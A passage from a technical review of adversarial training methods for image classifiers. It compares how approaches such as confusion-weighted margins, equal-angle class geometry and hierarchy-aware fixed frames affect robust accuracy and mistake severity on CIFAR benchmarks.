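| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.41% | 52.76% | 49.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.70% | 54.02% | 47.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Projection removal | 81.26% | 54.82% | 49.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.94% | 29.25% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 55.03% | 30.32% | 25.13% |
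| CIFAR-100 | Projection removal | 55.43% | 31.55% | 26.31% |

The method improves on MART throughout, but the baseline results come from earlier papers, so small differences in training could explain part of the gain. The small λ also makes it hard to credit the whole gain to the removal step.

Singh and colleagues also measured how well ten random CIFAR-100 classes separate under attack. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when images are closer to their own class than to the nearest other class. It rose from −0.008 to 0.009, so the classes still overlap heavily. A second score, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them, rose from 0.13 to 0.46. Neither score depends on which classes are close to each other.

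### Using the direction of errors

Some methods address long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. Tian and colleagues found that on balanced data, classifiers mistake each class in a pair for the other about equally often, but on long-tailed data they mostly mistake rare classes for common ones. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) use this pattern as a training signal in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*.

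Every ten epochs, they attack part of the training set and give each ordered pair of classes a weight:

$$G_{ij} = P_{ij} \, \sqrt{\frac{n_j}{n_{max}}} \, \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

P_ij is the share of attacked images of class i that the network labels j, n_j is the number of training images in class j, and d_ij is the distance between the centres of classes i and j after scaling them to length 1. The weight is largest for frequent errors in which the network mistakes one class for another that has similar features and many training images. This table uses invented numbers for a rare class, cat.

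| Wrong class | Share of attacked cats | Training images | Distance from cat | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 30% | 1,250 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Car | 10% | 5,000 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| Truck | 10% | 200 | 1.25 | 0.016 |

The method keeps the three largest weights for each class, rescales them, and adds a penalty whenever the true class's logit fails to exceed a selected wrong class's logit by a margin m:

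$$\sum_j G_{ij} \max(0, \; m - z_i + z_j)$$

In this example, the method would push cats away from dogs most strongly. It would also push cats further from cars than from trucks, even though cats are equally far from both, because cars are more common.

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 50 times as many training images as its smallest. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the test set has equal numbers of each class.

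| Training | All classes | Eight rarer classes | Two commonest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 30.1% | 16.7% | 84.0% |
| Full method without the margin penalty | 35.4% | 24.6% | 78.6% |
| Full method | 34.9% | 27.1% | 66.4% |

The margin penalty raises accuracy on the rarer classes by 2.5 points but lowers it on the two most common classes by 12 points, so average accuracy falls slightly. Most of the improvement over TRADES comes from the method's other parts, which correct for class frequency and give more weight to vulnerable classes. With a larger network under AutoAttack, the full method raised accuracy from 30.8% to 32.2% overall and from 17.3% to 22.7% on the rarer classes.

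Class frequency can affect which errors the margin penalty removes. If trucks are rare in the training data and aeroplanes are common, a network may label a truck as an aeroplane for that reason alone, and the penalty could then remove a severe error. On balanced data, where all classes are equally common, the same penalty would mainly target similar classes.

### Equal angles between classes

Spreading all the classes out equally separates them more thoroughly. Su and colleagues found this pattern after long adversarial training on balanced data. Imbalanced data can prevent it, and the features of rare classes may even merge.

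*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adds a loss that makes the angles between classes more equal. A second loss keeps the features of attacked images close to those typical of their class. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest.

| Added to adversarial training | Overall | Average over classes | Rare classes |
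|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.9% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
| Equal angles | 28.6% | 21.8% | 14.9% |
| Constraint on attacked features | 27.6% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| Full method | 34.6% | 27.4% | 20.0% |

Equal angles alone raise overall accuracy by 2.7 points. The full method raises it by 8.7 points, about twice the combined gain from its two parts, but it also changes the training attack, which may account for the rest of the gain.

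When the angles between the weights of different classes are all equal, no two classes are closer than any other two. With three classes, the weights of cat, dog and truck point 120° apart in a plane. The features of a typical cat image point in the same direction as the cat weights. If all the weights have length 1 and the features have length 2, the logits are 2 for cat and −1 for both dog and truck. The next table compares this arrangement with two others in which cat and dog are closer. Its last two columns give the size of the smallest change in the features that makes the network predict each wrong class.

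| Angle between cat and dog | Angle between truck and each animal | Change needed for dog | Change needed for truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 150° | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 100° | 130° | 1.53 | 1.81 |
| 120° | 120° | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The cat is harder to turn into a dog in the last row than in the first, but easier to turn into a truck. An attack that can change the features by 1.5 succeeds in the first row and fails in the last, so robust accuracy rises. An attack that can change them by 1.8 can turn the cat into a truck only in the last row. Equal angles could therefore prevent many mild errors but make the remaining errors less sensible.

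This is an inference from the geometry, not a measured result for robust models. The closest support comes from a study of standard training, *Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Liang and Davis, 2023). Liang and Davis write that the mistakes of an equal-angle classifier are "mainly random", but they offer this as a reason for their method and do not test it separately.

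The effect may be weaker in practice, for two reasons. Attacks change pixels, and the earlier layers may still turn a small change to a cat image into a large step towards "dog" and only a small one towards "truck". Test images also do not all lie at the class centre, so even a network with equally spaced weights can make sensible errors.

### Separating classes while keeping their order

Separating similar classes completely conflicts with preserving the relations between them. Full projection removal leaves a cat's features at right angles to those of its nearest dog, and Hou and colleagues' ideal gives every wrong class the same cosine. Both would erase the similarities that TRAIN copies from a standard model and that a teacher's soft labels convey.

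They need not conflict if separation stops earlier. In the table above, widening the angle between cat and dog from 60° to 100° adds 73% as much protection against "dog" as equal angles would, and truck is still harder to reach than dog.

Liang and Davis show one way to set such angles in advance. They fix the last layer's weights so that the cosine between two classes depends on d, the height at which the classes meet in a hierarchy of height D:

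$$S_{ij} = (1 - s)\, e^{-\gamma d / D} + s$$

The constant γ controls the spacing, and s is the lowest value from −1 to 1 for which vectors with these cosines exist. If cat and dog meet at height 1 and both meet truck at height 2, then γ = 1 gives a cosine of 0.21 between cat and dog and −0.26 between truck and either animal. An additional loss pulls each image's features towards the weights of its class. In standard training, the method made mistakes less severe without reducing accuracy on datasets whose hierarchies had between 3 and 12 levels.

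*Hier-COS* builds features that follow a hierarchy by combining orthogonal subspaces. A simple version would give all animals one shared direction and each species its own. If the shared and species components had equal length, cat and dog would have a cosine of 0.5, while each would have a cosine of 0 with truck. The network could distinguish cats from dogs by their own directions and still represent both as animals. Neither this method nor that of Liang and Davis involves adversarial training, so it remains open whether a robust model could keep such an arrangement under attack.

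Self-paced training combines separating similar classes with preserving the relations between classes, and the two work better together than separately. But the accuracy gains do not show which approach treats class relations correctly. On CIFAR-100, TRAIN improved on TRADES mainly on unchanged images. Projection removal, tested with a smaller network, was 2.5 points below TRADES on those images but 1.6 points above it under AutoAttack. Preserving relations may mainly recover information that adversarial training discards, while separating classes may mainly move the boundaries that attacks cross most often.

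A direct test would adversarially train three networks that differ only in their last layer: one with ordinary learned weights, one with weights fixed at equal angles, and one with weights fixed by a hierarchy. If the inference about equal angles is right, the equal-angle network should make more severe errors per image than the hierarchy network under attacks strong enough to reach distant classes.

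Average severity would be a poor way to judge the result of pushing similar classes apart. Suppose a network makes 30 errors at height 1 and 10 at height 2, for an average of 1.25. Pushing similar classes apart might remove 15 of the mild errors and none of the severe ones. The average would then rise to 1.4, even though the network makes no new mistakes. Karthik and colleagues found the reverse problem in hierarchy-aware classifiers, where additional mild errors misleadingly lowered the average.
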